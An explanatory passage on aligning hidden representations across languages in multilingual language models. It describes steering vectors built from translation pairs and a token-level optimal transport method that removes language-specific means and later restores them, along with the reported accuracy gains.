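Languages can also serve as environments. Multilingual models appear to process different languages in a partly shared space in their middle layers, and they tend to perform better in languages whose hidden states resemble those of their dominant language, usually English. Earlier methods for multilingual encoders subtracted each language's mean or standardized each feature within each language.

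Translations make the mean difference much cleaner than it is for most groups. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) averages the difference between the hidden states of the same questions and answers in two languages:

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z_i^{\text{target}}-z_i^{\text{source}}\big).$$

This equals the difference between the two means. Because the two texts in each pair have the same content, differences in topic largely cancel, which would not happen with unrelated texts.

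Complete alignment can still be harmful, because the model needs language information to answer in the right language. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates language from content. The method first removes the mean differences between 12 languages, which span at most 11 directions, and stores what it removed. It then matches each token to tokens in an English translation and moves its remaining representation towards theirs. Finally, it adds the stored language information back.

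The method uses the covariance only to rescale the distances between tokens, so that a few directions with large variance do not dominate the matching. It does not equalize covariances across languages.

This edit raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points, and the models still answered in the language of the question. Because the edit needs an English translation of every input, Yamamoto and colleagues also trained models to produce the aligned states themselves. These models outperformed existing alignment methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but their gains were smaller than those from the direct edit. The removal of language information also transferred only partly to new languages, since sentences in six languages not used to estimate the means still clustered somewhat by language.
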